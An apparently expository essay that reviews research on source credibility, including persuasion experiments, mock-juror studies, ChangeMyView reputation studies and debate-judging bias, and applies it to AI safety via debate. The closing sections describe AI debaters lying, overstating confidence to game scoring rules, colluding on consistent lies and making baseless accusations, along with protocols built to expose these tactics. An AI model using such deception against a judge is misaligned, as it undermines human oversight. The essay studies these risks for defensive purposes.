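When the description was mixed, readers who had more at stake thought carefully about the machine, but the source affected what they thought. Those who believed they were reading *Consumer Reports* thought more favourably of the same evidence than those who believed they were reading Kmart's pamphlet. *The role of mood and message ambiguity* (1994) reports a similar effect in readers the experimenters had made sad. When the arguments were ambiguous, these readers relied more on the source than happy readers did, and the source biased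 their thoughts about the message. A judge who trusts A could likewise study the quotation about cash at bank at length and still accept A's interpretation.

Careful readers can also be better at telling good cues from bad ones. In a 1998 experiment by Darke and colleagues, which Chaiken and Ledgerwood describe, students learned that 80% of those polled supported or opposed compulsory exams. Students who would not be affected by the exams gave a poll of ten people as much weight as a poll of a thousand. Those who might have to take the exams were more persuaded by the larger poll, which was more reliable.

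### Mock jurors and expert witnesses

In most of these experiments, a single source addressed people who were not asked for a verdict. Cooper, Bennett and Sukel (1996), in *Complex Scientific Testimony*, came closer to a debate by having two experts contradict each other. They showed 54 adults from the Princeton area an hour-long video of a trial in which a man claimed that industrial chemicals called PCBs had given him cancer. In one version, the man's expert had degrees from prestigious universities, 45 published articles on cancer and the editorship of a journal. In the other, he had studied at obscure institutions and published much less. The man's expert also used either plain or technical language, for example "liver disease" or "hepatomegaly". Four graduate students in molecular biology judged that the plain and technical versions conveyed the same information. The defence's expert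 always used technical language and had impressive credentials.

| Plaintiff's expert | Jurors voting for the plaintiff | Average estimated probability that PCBs caused the illness |
|---|---|---|
| Technical, impressive credentials | 91% | 96% |
| Technical, modest credentials | 64% | 49% |
| Plain, impressive credentials | 64% | 53% |
| Plain, modest credentials | 83% | 70% |

Cooper and colleagues concluded that jurors relied on credentials when they could not follow the testimony. They report p = .001 for the difference between 91% and 64%, but that does not fit the size of the groups. About 11 of the 12 jurors in the first group and 10 of the 16 in the second must have voted for the plaintiff, and the test they used (Fisher's exact test) gives a p of about .18 for those numbers. The probability estimates are better evidence that credentials mattered, since the gap between 96% and 49%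 is large.

Technical language seems to have worked as an authority cue only for the expert with strong credentials. When he used it, the average estimate rose from 53% to 96%, although he conveyed the same information. The expert with modest credentials did no better with technical language, and perhaps worse. When both testified plainly, he did slightly better than the expert with strong credentials, though the difference could be due to chance. Cooper and colleagues speculated that jurors expect an eminent scientist to be hard to follow and are put off when he isn't.

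The reason complexity made the difference is less clear. In a quiz on the testimony, jurors answered 7.27 of 10 questions correctly on average, and the four groups did about equally well. The quiz may have been too easy to show which jurors had trouble following the testimony.

The experiment also only partly tests the expectation that credibility matters most where claims are hardest to check. Cooper and colleagues varied how easily jurors could understand a claim, but not how easily they could verify it. Jurors could understand the plain statement that PCBs had caused cancer in rats, but nobody in the trial offered them a way to check either that statement or the technical one.

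In a pilot study, 14 people watched only the part of the video where the plaintiff's expert gave his credentials. They rated his expertise 8.29 out of 10 when his credentials were impressive and 5.43 when they were modest. They also found him more trustworthy with the impressive credentials, by 7.31 to 6.07. If people infer honesty from expertise in this way, it will be hard to test the effect of a speaker seeming to lack only one of Aristotle's three qualities.

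The jurors heard no cross-examination and did not discuss the case together, either of which might have weakened or strengthened the effect of credentials. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*, jurors, attorneys and judges are poor at evaluating the quality of expert evidence, and cross-examination or an opposing expert helps jurors notice flaws only some of the time. Jurors do take some account of experts' interests. In *The "Hired Gun" Effect*, Cooper and Neuhaus (2000) found that mock jurors disliked and disbelieved experts who testified often and for high fees.

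### Whether people can tell who is honest

Hovland and Weiss's students already had opinions about *Pravda*, but a judge who has never met either debater has to infer their honesty from their behaviour, and people are not good at this. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined the results of 206 documents covering 24,483 people who tried to tell lies from truths without training or equipment. These people were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognised 61% of true statements but only 47% of lies.

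A judge's impression that a speaker is honest is therefore weak evidence. With these rates, people take 61% of truths and 53% of lies for the truth. If a judge is 40% sure that A is telling the truth, and A then comes across as honest, the judge's confidence should rise to

(0.4 × 0.61) / (0.4 × 0.61 + 0.6 × 0.53) ≈ 0.43.

Bond and DePaulo also found that people look more deceptive when they are eager for others to believe them. Both debaters want to win, so an honest debater may well look deceptive.

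Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) are more optimistic about listeners. In *Epistemic Vigilance*, they argue that if listeners believed everything, speakers would exploit them until listening no longer benefited them. Since people do keep listening, they must have ways of protecting themselves. They distinguish vigilance towards the source (whether the speaker is competent and well disposed) from vigilance towards the content (whether a claim fits what the listener already believes). Speakers whom listeners don't trust can offer arguments, which listeners can assess for themselves.

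Hugo Mercier, one of the co-authors, defended this view in *How Gullible Are We?* (2017). He argued that propaganda and political campaigns usually change few minds, and that people tend to give others' opinions too little weight compared with their own. He thinks people err more often by rejecting true messages than by accepting false ones.

Mercier's view is compatible with the figures on lie detection. The people in those experiments were mostly judging strangers, with no knowledge of their past and little chance to check what they said, so they had to rely on demeanour. The vigilance that Sperber and colleagues describe depends on knowing something about the speaker or the subject. A judge who knows nothing about A or about company accounts has little basis for vigilance, and may reject a true claim because it sounds strange, as the king of Siam did. B can help by giving the judge something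 to compare with A's claims.

### Criticisms and replications

Petty and colleagues chose strong arguments that had produced mostly favourable thoughts in an earlier group of students, and weak arguments that had produced mostly counterarguments. Strong arguments chosen this way are bound to persuade people who think about them, but the experiment also discovered that whether arguments were strong or weak made more difference to students who might have to take the exam. An invalid argument that most students found impressive would have counted as strong, so the results do not show that people who think carefully can recognise valid or sound reasoning.

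These experiments also used questions with no correct answer. Nobody could say whether Missouri should introduce the exam, so a student who deferred to the Carnegie Commission may have been acting sensibly. Measuring how often credentials mislead judges requires questions with known answers.

Most of the participants were students. Hovland and Weiss also warned that their participants were a captive audience, and that people who can choose what to read might behave differently. This matters less for debate judges, since they have to listen to both sides.

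Attempts to repeat the work on argument quality have had mixed results. A 1983 experiment by Cacioppo, Petty and Morris found that strong arguments make more difference to people with a high *need for cognition*, meaning people who enjoy thinking. FORRT's *Effects of need for cognition on message evaluation, recall, and persuasion*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, describes a repeat of the experiment by a project called Many Labs 3, with 2,365 participants. Strong arguments persuaded people more than weak ones, and the difference in argument quality accounted for about 3% of the variation in responses. But the project found no reliable sign that this effect depended on how much people enjoyed thinking.

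Petty and Cacioppo replied that the project's procedure had several weaknesses. Luttrell, Petty and Xu (2017) then compared it with a revised procedure and found the original effect only with the revised one. Ebersole and colleagues (2017), in *Observe, Hypothesize, Test, Repeat*, tried the revised procedure at nine sites with 1,219 people. They also found the effect, but it was much smaller (f² = 0.025, or about 2% of the variation), and they could not confirm that the revised procedure worked better than the old one. The effect is probably real but small. None of these studies varied the speaker's credibility, so they test only half of what Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman claimed.

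Johnson and Eagly's (1989) meta-analysis, *Effects of Involvement on Persuasion*, confirmed that strong arguments persuade people more when the outcome will affect them. When an issue involved people's values instead, they were harder to persuade. According to the dissertation *The effects of involvement, argument strength, and topic knowledge on persuasion*, the evidence that involvement makes people process messages without bias is "somewhat unstable".

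Chanthika Pornpitakpan reviewed five decades of research in *The Persuasiveness of Source Credibility* (2004) and concluded that credible sources are generally more persuasive than less credible ones, though this depends on the message, the audience and the circumstances. Wilson and Sherrell (1993), in *Source Effects in Communication and Persuasion Research*, estimated that a source's expertise explained about 16% of the variation in persuasion. They averaged only studies with statistically significant results, so the true figure is probably lower. Experimenters also tend to compare extremes, such as a national commission and a school class, and two debaters seldom differ that much.

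Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) objected to both models. They argued that people treat a speaker's expertise and arguments in the same way, as evidence for a conclusion. Experimenters had usually described the source in a line and set out the arguments at length, so people who made little effort would naturally rely on the source. When Kruglanski and Thompson made the information about the source long and demanding, it had more influence on people with something at stake than on others. A judge who studies A's record closely before deciding how much to believe may therefore be thinking as hard as one who studies A's arguments.

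## Reputation and status in human debates

Laboratory experimenters choose the name a reader sees above an article, but speakers in real debates earn their reputations, often by winning earlier debates. A well-known debater may therefore win because people trust the name or because the arguments are good, and we cannot tell which from a list of winners. To measure the effect of reputation, researchers need a way to change it without changing the arguments.

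The best attempts use ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where a user posts an opinion and other users, called challengers, try to change the poster's mind. The poster acts as the judge, though not a neutral one, and awards a point, called a delta, to a challenger who persuades them. The forum displays each challenger's total beside their username.

### A million debates

In *Influence via Ethos*, Manzoor, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied seven years of these debates. They use "ethos" to mean the number of points a challenger has already earned, which is closer to Isocrates' use of the word than to Aristotle's. They estimate that ten more points increase a challenger's chance of success by 31% of the forum's average success rate.

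Challengers won only 3.5% of the 1,026,201 debates between March 2013 and October 2019, according to *Equitable Persuasion in Incentivized Deliberation* (Manzoor, 2020), a talk on the project. A 31% increase over that average would raise the chance of success to about 4.6%. The talk gave a slightly smaller estimate of 26%, or 0.91 percentage points. Ten reputation points is also a large difference on this forum, since in half of the debates the challenger had no more than one.

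The researchers could not just compare challengers who had many points with those who had few, because people who argue well earn more points. They needed an *instrument*, something that affects a challenger's points but is otherwise unrelated to whether the challenger succeeds today. They chose the challenger's average place in the queue of replies to earlier posts. A challenger who replies twentieth gets less of the poster's attention than one who replies first, and has fewer unused arguments to choose from. Two equally good challengers could therefore have different numbers of points because one had usually replied later.

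Manzoor and his co-authors compared challengers who replied to the same post, so that nobody could look persuasive merely by choosing posters who were easy to persuade. They also took account of each challenger's skill, which they measured as the percentage of earlier debates the challenger had won, and of the challenger's place in the present queue. In simplified form, their model is

success = β₁ × reputation + β₂ × skill + β₃ × place in queue + g(post, text) + error,

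where β₁ is the effect they wanted to measure and g stands for whatever the post and the wording of the reply contribute. They did not assume any particular form for g. Instead, they trained neural networks to predict success, reputation, skill, present place and average past place from the post and the wording, and subtracted the predictions from the actual values. They then used what was left of the past places to isolate differences in reputation, and checked whether those differences went with differences in success.

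### What the instrument has to assume

To serve as an instrument, the past places must substantially affect reputation, and they did. The F-statistic, the usual measure of an instrument's strength, was above 3,000, and statisticians generally worry when it falls below about 10.

The other assumption, which is harder to check, is that a challenger's past places in the queue affect success only through the points on display, once the researchers have allowed for the post, the text, skill and the present place. In another talk, *Influence via Ethos*, Manzoor (2021) pointed out that this would fail if challengers chose posts according to how early they expected to reply, so the model includes the present place. But people who habitually reply early may also be keener and may answer a poster's follow-up questions more quickly. If that helps them persuade people, the estimated effect of their points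 would include some of that benefit.

Practice is another possible explanation, because among challengers with the same success rate, those with more points have argued more often. For example, someone who has won 5% of 200 debates has 10 points, and someone who has won 5% of 400 has 20. Manzoor checked whether individual users became more persuasive as they took part in more debates, and found a change of only about a hundredth of a percentage point for every hundred debates.

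This makes practice an unlikely explanation, but it does not fit well with the main result. An average challenger earns 3.5 points in a hundred debates, and by the same talk's estimate, those points should raise the chance of success by about 0.3 percentage points. Extra points may stop mattering once a user has hundreds of them, as the users with the longest records would.

The published abstract claims that reputation matters "above and beyond the validity, strength, and presentation" of the arguments. In the 2020 version, the neural networks received each reply as a list of 4,926 numbers, one for each word in the vocabulary. The list presumably records which words a reply contains but not their order, so "31 is less than 40" and "40 is less than 31" would produce the same list. It cannot show whether an argument is valid, so the claim about validity depends much more on the instrument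 than on the analysis of the text.

### Hiding the points

Manzoor, Jo and Montgomery (2022), in *Status Biases in Deliberation Online*, avoided most of these difficulties by running an experiment. They divided 19,965 challengers into seven bands by how many points they had. With the moderators' consent, they then hid the points of about half the challengers in each band, chosen at random, from 27 December 2020 to 5 March 2021. The forum's software restored a challenger's points whenever the challenger earned another, so they ran a program every minute to hide them again.

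Averaged over everyone, hiding the points made no detectable difference. The table shows what happened when the researchers separated the challengers into three groups.

| Points before the experiment | Challengers | Change in persuasion rate when hidden (percentage points) | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–9 | 18,892 | −0.09 | .56 |
| 10–39 | 844 | +1.20 | .010 |
| 40 or more | 229 | −2.32 | .043 |

When points were hidden, the middle group's persuasion rate was 84% higher than that of similar challengers whose points remained visible, while the top group's was 41% lower. These percentages imply that the middle group persuaded about 1.4% of posters with visible points and 2.6% with hidden points, while the top group persuaded about 5.7% and 3.3%. Most of the top group's advantage over the middle group therefore disappeared when points were hidden. The rest may reflect better arguments, or a reputation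 among posters who recognised the usernames.

Strangely, having 10 or 20 points is worse than having none. Manzoor, Jo and Montgomery suggest that posters don't notice a total below 10, notice one between 10 and 19 but think poorly of it, and are impressed only by much larger totals. This is possible, but they proposed it after seeing the results. They also chose the three groups after seeing how the seven bands differed, so the p-values make the evidence look somewhat stronger than it is. Of the seven bands, only those for 10 to 19 points and for at least 100 points (72 people) showed a significant effect separately.

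The 84% figure also depends on how the researchers averaged. They calculated a rate for each person and then averaged those rates, so someone who replied once counted as much as someone who replied hundreds of times. If we instead add up all the replies, with visible and hidden points together, the middle group persuaded 5.8% of the posters it challenged and the top group 6.5%. The 84% figure is so large partly because the middle group's average per person was so low.

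### Long replies and cross-examination

In both studies, reputation mattered more when a challenger wrote at length. In his 2021 talk, Manzoor compared the effects of reputation and skill. Reputation accounted for 82% of their combined effect when replies were short and 89% when they were long. Its share was 83% when the poster had written a long post, which may be a sign of caring about the subject, and 90% when the post was short. In the experiment, hiding the points of people who had at least 100 hurt those who wrote the longest replies 6.45 percentage points more than those who wrote the shortest.

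The researchers interpret these results as heuristic processing by readers with too much to take in. The evidence from the experiment is thin, since dividing 72 people into four groups by length leaves about 18 in each. The researchers also did not assign reply length, and people who choose to write long replies may differ in other ways. They found no similar pattern among challengers with 10 to 19 points. But if the interpretation is right, a debater with a good reputation has a reason to write more than the judge can comfortably read.

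Points also seem to affect how closely posters examine a challenger's reply. Manzoor, Jo and Montgomery trained a language model to recognise when a poster was countering a particular part of the reply. Posters countered more of the reply when they could see that the challenger had between 1 and 39 points than when the points were hidden. They countered less of it when they could see that the challenger had 40 or more, but that difference was not statistically significant. The measure is rough, because the model found fewer than half of the passages it should have found.

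If the pattern is real, reputation can affect a verdict even when a judge decides only on arguments that survive questioning. In the dispute about the cash reserves, a judge who sees that A has won a hundred debates may never ask what follows the sentence about cash at bank. The judge would then reject B's case because of an untested argument.

### What hiding a speaker does

Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca's account suggests that anonymity should weaken the influence of prestige without removing it. The experiment is consistent with this, but it also shows that hiding a speaker's reputation does not put them in a neutral position, because a challenger with hidden points looked exactly like one who had never persuaded anybody. Posters could see the points of the other half of the challengers, which gave them a reason to take a blank space for inexperience. They would not have the same reason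 in a forum that hid everybody's points, so we cannot use the figures of 84% and 41% to predict what would happen there.

Challengers also compete for the same posters. If hiding A's points makes B look better by comparison, the experiment partly measures B's gain as well as A's loss. The researchers assumed that hiding one person's points did not affect anyone else's success, but acknowledged that this may be false.

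They call the effect of visible points a "status bias", but neither study can show that the points led posters to worse conclusions, because most opinions on such a forum have no answer that a researcher could look up. Points are a kind of track record, but Goldman valued records of being right, whereas ChangeMyView awards points for being persuasive. A hundred points would show that A is good at changing people's minds, which should reassure the judge only if A usually did so by telling the truth.

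The researchers suspected that hiding everybody's points would make people less willing to take part, since many enjoy earning them. They suggested a forum might instead replace the numbers with a vaguer signal, such as a colour, or show the numbers only after an extra click.

Persuading one person can also help a speaker persuade others. *Emergent Influence Networks in Good-Faith Online Discussions* (2023), a study of unmoderated online debates, reports that a user's position in the network of replies affects how persuasive the user is, and that this position becomes more dominant once others recognise that the user has persuaded somebody. This resembles the snowball effect that Perelman described, but it involves a whole community's opinion of a speaker.

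### The voters' own beliefs

On Debate.org, users debated each other and, as in a tournament, onlookers voted. These onlookers were other users with opinions of their own. According to *Exploring the Role of Argument Structure in Online Debate Persuasion* (2020), Esin Durmus and Claire Cardie's studies from 2018 and 2019 showed that the audience's beliefs and characteristics are important in explaining who persuades whom. Earlier research had concentrated on the debaters' language.

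Voters' prior beliefs make it hard to measure credibility from votes. If a religious voter sides with a religious debater, the voter may trust the debater more because they share a faith, or may have already agreed with the conclusion. The vote would be the same in either case. One reason to prefer questions on which judges start out undecided, such as a question about company accounts for a judge with no opinion on them, is that they rule out the second explanation.

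The same paper reports that a debater's skill, estimated from the text of earlier debates, helps predict whether the debater will convince the audience. A good record thus predicts success partly because it reflects ability. A judge can reasonably expect more from an experienced debater, but can still make the mistake of crediting the debater with arguments they didn't make.

### The rules for tournament judges

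Tournament organisers try to get judges to judge debates on the arguments. A judging guide from the World Schools Debating Championships says a judge should act as an average, intelligent listener who knows about current affairs but does not let specialist knowledge interfere. Judges have much the same aim in British Parliamentary debate, the format of the world and European university championships. *Comparing experienced judges and lay judges* describes this aim as emulating a "typical, educated, intelligent person".

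These rules stop a judge from deciding a debate on facts that neither side mentioned. They also leave more of the debaters' claims unverified. A judge who was an accountant might know that companies can count short-term deposits as reserves, but would have to judge as if they didn't. B would then need to explain the point, and A would have a chance to answer it. If neither explained it well, the judge would again have to choose whose word to take.

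American policy debate relies more on quoted evidence, and its judges commonly treat a claim as conceded if the other side never answers it. This convention keeps judges from making arguments on a debater's behalf. But it gives silence far too much weight as evidence of truth, because the judge acts as though an unanswered claim were certain. Debaters can exploit this by speaking very fast and making more claims than their opponents have time to answer.

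Speakers can also gain credibility by quoting other people. *Decoding Human and AI Persuasion in National College Debate* (2025) rates the ethos of prepared arguments from 0 to 2. An argument gets 0 if it cites an unreliable source that nobody can find from the citation, and 2 if it cites a peer-reviewed article. The rating leaves out the speaker's own character. It also depends little on whether the article supports the claim, so a debater could get a 2 with a quotation as misleading as A's.

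### Gender and speaker scores

University tournaments publish many of their scores, and researchers have used them mostly to study gender. In the *Monash Debating Review* (2013), Emma Pierson analysed 35,062 speaker scores from thirteen European championships and one world championship. Men scored on average 1.2 points more per round than women.

Men had also attended more championships, and each additional year of experience was associated with about 1.8 more points per round. Pierson calculated that the difference in experience explained part of the gap but probably not all of it. She also tested judges for bias. Between 17% and 20% showed a statistically significant preference for one gender, when only about 5% should do so by chance, but no single judge's preference remained significant after she corrected for the number of judges tested. Among 17 judges who had worked at both the European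 and the world championships in 2013, those who favoured men at one tended to favour men at the other (p = .03).

Pierson drew only cautious conclusions. For instance, women scored 0.6 points better than usual when the topic concerned gender. They might have known more about those topics, or judges might have found them more credible when they made the same arguments. The scores cannot show which. Pierson recommended experiments that change the speaker's gender and keep the speech the same.

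In *Words Matter?*, Nguyễn (2021) analysed 1,517 speech transcripts from leading university tournaments, along with the speakers' scores. Women scored lower than men, but not because they were assigned harsher judges, since the organisers assign topics, sides, opponents and judges at random. Women hedged and hesitated more than men, spoke in a more personal style, and gave longer and vaguer answers to opponents' questions. Nguyễn found no reliable evidence that judges in the same debate applied different standards to men and women, except on hesitations. The abstract of *The (great) Persuasion Divide?*, her paper on the same transcripts, attributes the gap to features of the speeches "rather than discrimination".

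A hesitation is not a flaw in an argument, and a hedge can make a claim more accurate. Judges who deduct points for them may be treating fluency as a sign of competence, which Goldman warned novices about. They could apply this standard equally to men and women and still reward an appearance of knowledge over the quality of the reasoning. Nguyễn's measures count types of words, so they cannot show how good the arguments were.

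She also found that panels with more women were harsher towards female speakers. In a summary of her thesis, Nguyen (2021) reports that accomplished male chairs gave men relatively higher scores in debates between highly ranked teams, and that this explained part of the overall gap.

Studies of American high school debate differ on the size of the gender gap. Victory Briefs' *New Evidence on Gender Disparities in Competitive High School Lincoln-Douglas Debate* covers 4,666 competitors in a one-on-one format. Boys won 3.7 percentage points more of their preliminary rounds than girls and were 12 points more likely to win an elimination round. Myles's *Gender Bias in High School Congressional Debate Scores* found hardly any difference at Ohio tournaments from 2013 to 2020, where 31.28% of girls and 32.64% of boys received high scores. The contests differ in many ways, so comparing them doesn't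 show why the gap is larger in one than in the other.

### Accent, university and home region

In the same issue of the Monash Debating Review, Gemma Buckley and Melanie Tedja report on their survey of 1,022 debaters about discrimination. Of those who spoke English as a second language, 40% said they had experienced it. Many respondents also thought teams from Sydney, Oxford or Harvard could win more easily, regardless of how well they debated. Buckley describes judges who refused to give her team a clear win because they "couldn't understand anything" Tedja had said, although Tedja was teaching undergraduates in English at the time.

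The survey cannot show how often this happens. Its title was "Experiences of discrimination in debating", and the organisers circulated it on Facebook, so people with bad experiences may have been more likely to answer. It also measured debaters' beliefs rather than judges' votes, and a team that has just lost to Oxford may prefer to blame Oxford's reputation.

Some respondents defended judges who preferred fluent speakers, arguing that debating is an exercise in public speaking. This is reasonable if the purpose is to reward good speaking, but if it is to find out which side is right, Buckley and Tedja are correct that judges should assess the logic and evidence behind a speaker's words. A judge who cannot understand a speaker may be unable to do this, but a few grammatical mistakes do not make a figure from the accounts less accurate.

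Kate Falkenstein studied judges' regional loyalties using results from early elimination rounds at the world championships in Berlin and Manila. She grouped teams and judges as North American, European or Australasian. When one team had at least two judges from its own region and another team had none, the first advanced 64% of the time and the second 20%. The gap might exist because the best teams come from the regions that supply the most judges, but lower-ranked teams also seemed to do better with a judge from their own region. In a statistical model of the Berlin results that included the teams' rankings, only the presence of an experienced judge from a team's region predicted whether that team advanced.

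Falkenstein doubted that the judges were deliberately cheating. When the opponents had one experienced judge from their home region, a team with two did no better than a team with one. If judges had simply voted for their own region, the extra vote would have helped. She thought it more likely that judges found familiar styles and arguments easier to appreciate, and that a team suffered when nobody on the panel could explain its case sympathetically. There were only 26 of these two-against-one comparisons, but the results suggest that a speaker's credibility can depend on who is judging, even when everyone hears the same speech.

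### Reputation, skill and speaking order

None of these tournament studies separates a team's reputation from its skill. Oxford's teams may win because judges expect them to be good, because they are good, or both. Controlling for a team's ranking does not solve the problem, because the ranking depends on earlier victories, and the judges who awarded those may also have been influenced by the team's name. The same problem affects Hyde and Kay's finding that 74% of the debaters they surveyed had felt that the presence of a highly experienced male speaker deprived them of success or an opportunity. Such a speaker may have intimidated the judges or may have argued better.

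The tournament studies do not measure the effect of speaking first or last. On ChangeMyView, replying later reduces a challenger's chance of persuading the original poster. Manzoor put the loss at 0.88 percentage points for a reply about 24 places further back. But a poster may get tired or stop reading before reaching the later replies, while a tournament judge has to listen to every speech, so this figure is weak evidence about speaking order in formal debates.

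An experiment like the one Pierson proposed for gender could settle the question about reputation. Researchers could give judges the transcript of a real debate and attribute one team's speeches to Oxford for half of the judges and to an unknown college for the rest. If the same speeches won more often under Oxford's name, skill could not explain the difference. Transcripts would also remove accents and hesitations, so comparing these judges with others who heard recordings could show how much those matter.

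## What AI debate removes from the speaker's character and what it leaves

The speakers in the experiments and records above were all human. A short argument would carry the results over to AI debate:

1. Judges rely on a speaker's credibility when they cannot check what the speaker says.
2. Developers want AI debate for questions whose answers judges cannot check.
3. So the verdicts will follow the debaters' credibility.

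The argument omits a premise it needs, that one debater seems more credible than the other. If a judge finds both equally credible, credibility cannot decide between them. The conclusion is also worrying only if the debater who seems more credible is often wrong. If honest AI systems usually seemed more honest, a judge who followed credibility would do well.

### Whether judges who cannot check rely on credibility

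Aristotle expected something like this. The best evidence for it comes from experiments that varied the use of the Carnegie Commission's name or expert witnesses' credentials while keeping the content the same. The name and credentials sometimes swayed people a good deal.

But neither experiment shows that being unable to check a claim is enough to make people rely on credibility. None of the students or jurors could check the claims, yet the students who might have to take the exam largely ignored the Commission's name.

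A judge who cannot check can also look for contradictions, notice which points an opponent fails to answer, or report 50% confidence in each side. The premise is probably true as a tendency, and more so for judges who are tired or indifferent.

### Standing that the rules remove

If debaters A and B in the dispute about the cash reserves are AI systems, several common rules make it hard for either to have higher standing than the other.

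**Two copies of one model.** Irving and colleagues proposed giving both debaters the same weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves. They wanted an even match, because a much stronger debater might tell lies that the weaker one could not refute. Copies also have the same qualifications and general record, so two of Goldman's sources of evidence about experts no longer favour either side. They also suggested letting each debater see the other's earlier internal computations. They thought this would make a deliberate lie trivial for the opponent to discover, though the opponent would still have to refute it before the judge.

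The disadvantage of using copies is that they tend to make the same mistakes. If the model has wrongly learned that companies never count short-term deposits as reserves, B will not mention the deposits, and the judge can infer very little from B's silence. For the same reason, agreement between A and B is weak evidence.

An experimenter can call the debaters A and B without revealing which models they are. This hides both debaters' records, so neither looks inexperienced by comparison, as challengers with hidden points may have on ChangeMyView. The judge may still trust or distrust AI systems in general, but this affects both debaters equally.

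Irving and colleagues recommended that experiments with human debaters assign sides at random so that one debater has to lie, because people might otherwise tell the truth out of habit. An assigned advocate's bare assertion is no evidence, as the calculation for advocates showed. In the training they proposed, however, each debater chooses its own answer, and both may choose the same one. That choice could give the judge some evidence of what the model believes. Experiments with assigned sides therefore remove more of the speaker's testimony than the original proposal would.

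Irving and colleagues also considered holding two debates on each question, with each debater speaking first in one of them. If a judge tends to give the last speaker ten extra points out of a hundred, both debaters get them once and the advantage cancels out, though the judge has twice as much to read. Having the debaters swap answers similarly cancels the advantage of any habit of speech that distinguishes them. Swapping does not help if the judge already believed the false answer, because that advantage stays with the answer rather than the debater.

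Because only one debater can win, the judge doesn't need either to have what Aristotle called goodwill, as long as each gains by exposing the other. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters when both act honestly, but rejected the idea. They argued that nobody can define honesty well enough in advance, and that two debaters who could both win might collude by telling consistent lies.

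Software that verifies quotations removes the need to trust a debater about what a document contains. Irving and colleagues thought some check of this kind was essential, since debating how a coin landed is useless if nobody can ever reveal the coin. Verification can also discourage lies about things that nobody has yet revealed. Irving and colleagues built a website where two people argue over whether a hidden photograph shows a cat or a dog, and each may show the judge only one pixel in the entire game. If Alice says a pixel is green and Bob knows it isn't, he can reveal it and win, so by not revealing it he concedes that she is right. They found it extremely difficult to lie in this game, but they had only played it informally.

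By the same reasoning, A would be foolish to invent a sentence from the annual report if B could display the real page. But A's quotation about cash at bank is genuine and would pass the software's check.

### What a machine's manner still conveys

Even with all these rules, the judge still reads two speeches, and Aristotle held that character should come from the speech itself. *Towards an Ethos of Machines* (Hinton, 2025) applies Aristotle's account to language models. It does not discuss debates between them, but its classification helps to show what is left of the speaker's character.

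Hinton divides the sources of a machine's credibility into three groups. Some are the same as a human's, such as access to the facts. Others are "parasitic" on human ones, such as accent, tone, style and hints of a personality. These suggest something about a person's education and experience, but a machine has no schooling or upbringing for them to reflect. The rest are specific to machines, such as reliable hardware and the competence and intentions of the system's makers. Hinton calls the makers' attitudes and choices the "zero persona" because they underlie the character the machine presents.

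Two copies of one model, A and B, have the same makers, and if both can read the accounts, they also have the same facts. Under Hinton's classification, A can therefore seem more credible than B mainly because of its style. A judge would be wrong to take A's assured prose as a sign of better training, though the same inference is sometimes reasonable about people.

Hinton also thinks that what a machine says affects users more than its reputation does. The press has often warned that language models make things up, yet students and lawyers keep citing references and cases that do not exist. He suggests that people know the danger but find the machine credible once they are talking to it. This is plausible, but he offers no experiment, and a lawyer in a hurry might rely on a system without finding it especially credible. If he is right, hiding the debaters' names removes a fairly small part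 of their influence.

Confidence is the easiest of these cues to produce, and badly designed rules can reward it. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) describe testing debate with human debaters and judges, and revising the rules as they discovered dishonest tactics. In one of their examples, a claim has a 98% chance of being true. An honest debater says 98%, while a dishonest one says 99.99%. If the rules favor whoever gave the higher probability to the actual outcome, the dishonest debater wins 98 times out of 100.

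Their remedy is to score debaters with a rule under which stating one's real belief gives the best expected score. With a logarithmic score, for example, the honest debater expects

0.98 log₂(0.98) + 0.02 log₂(0.02) ≈ −0.14,

and the dishonest one expects about −0.27, because the rare mistake is so expensive. But somebody has to find out whether the claim was true before anyone can calculate the score. A judge who never finds out can only compare how sure the debaters sounded.

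**Technical vocabulary** is harder to remove because some arguments need it. Irving and colleagues worried that sophisticated arguments would depend on concepts the judge cannot understand. The judge could ask A to explain "liquidity classification" in plain words, but might not be able to tell whether the explanation was accurate.

**Apparent candour** can be honest or tactical. Irving and colleagues wanted judges to reward a debater who admits ignorance, but only if the debater successfully argues that the ignorance is justified, since otherwise debaters could always win by saying that nobody knows. Hinton expects admissions to hurt a machine more than a person, because people expect computers to have the facts. He mentions that Alphabet's shares fell more than 7% in a day after its chatbot Bard made a mistake about a space telescope. The fall shows what investors thought about Alphabet's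 prospects, and a debate judge might well react differently to a machine saying "I was wrong about the opening balance."

**Attacks on the opponent's honesty** also remain possible, and the rules may encourage them. Irving and colleagues suggested telling judges to punish misleading behaviour that the other debater exposes, even if the original question then goes unanswered. This gives B a good reason to point out the line about deposits, but A also has a reason to accuse B of deception without evidence.

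Barnes and Christiano found a way to check some of these accusations, though it would not work with human debaters. Whenever a debater makes a statement, the system saves a copy of that debater. The opponent can later question the copy, which doesn't know how the debate has gone since. B could ask the saved copy of A whether "cash at bank" included short-term deposits. If the copy says no, the quotation does not show that total reserves fell. If it says yes, B can quote the next line of the report against that answer. If A now gives a different answer from the copy, the judge can see the contradiction without knowing any accounting.

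### Narrowing a dispute until the judge can check it

Irving and colleagues' main reply to the carry-over argument addresses its other premise, that AI debate is for questions whose answers judges cannot check. They agree that the judge cannot check the whole answer, but they expect the debaters to gradually narrow their disagreement to one small step that the judge can check. If they do, the debaters' credibility no longer matters when the judge decides.

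Suppose the company keeps its reserves in 1,024 accounts. A says they total 31 million, and B says 44 million. Each then states a total for the first 512 accounts and a total for the rest. Since their grand totals differ, they must disagree about at least one half. They divide that half the same way, and after ten rounds they disagree about the balance of a single account. The judge can then check one bank statement to see which of them gave the right balance, even if A sounded far more expert than B throughout.

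The method works even for enormous problems, such as Irving and colleagues' example of counting the prime numbers below some very large number. Nobody could list all the primes below a 300-digit number, but about a thousand halvings would narrow a dispute about the count to whether one particular number is prime, which a computer can test quickly.

They also proved a general result, using an ideal judge, H, in place of a person. H is a procedure whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the question *q*. In the table, ∃x means "there is some statement x", and ∀y means "whatever reply y the opponent makes".

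| What the judge hears | When the answer is yes | Problems this can settle |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question | H(q) | P: problems the judge can solve alone |
| One AI system's statement | ∃x H(q, x) | NP: problems with answers the judge can check |
| A statement and a reply | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | Σ₂P: problems with answers that survive every objection |
| A long exchange | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂ …) | PSPACE: problems a computer can solve with feasible memory, however long it takes |

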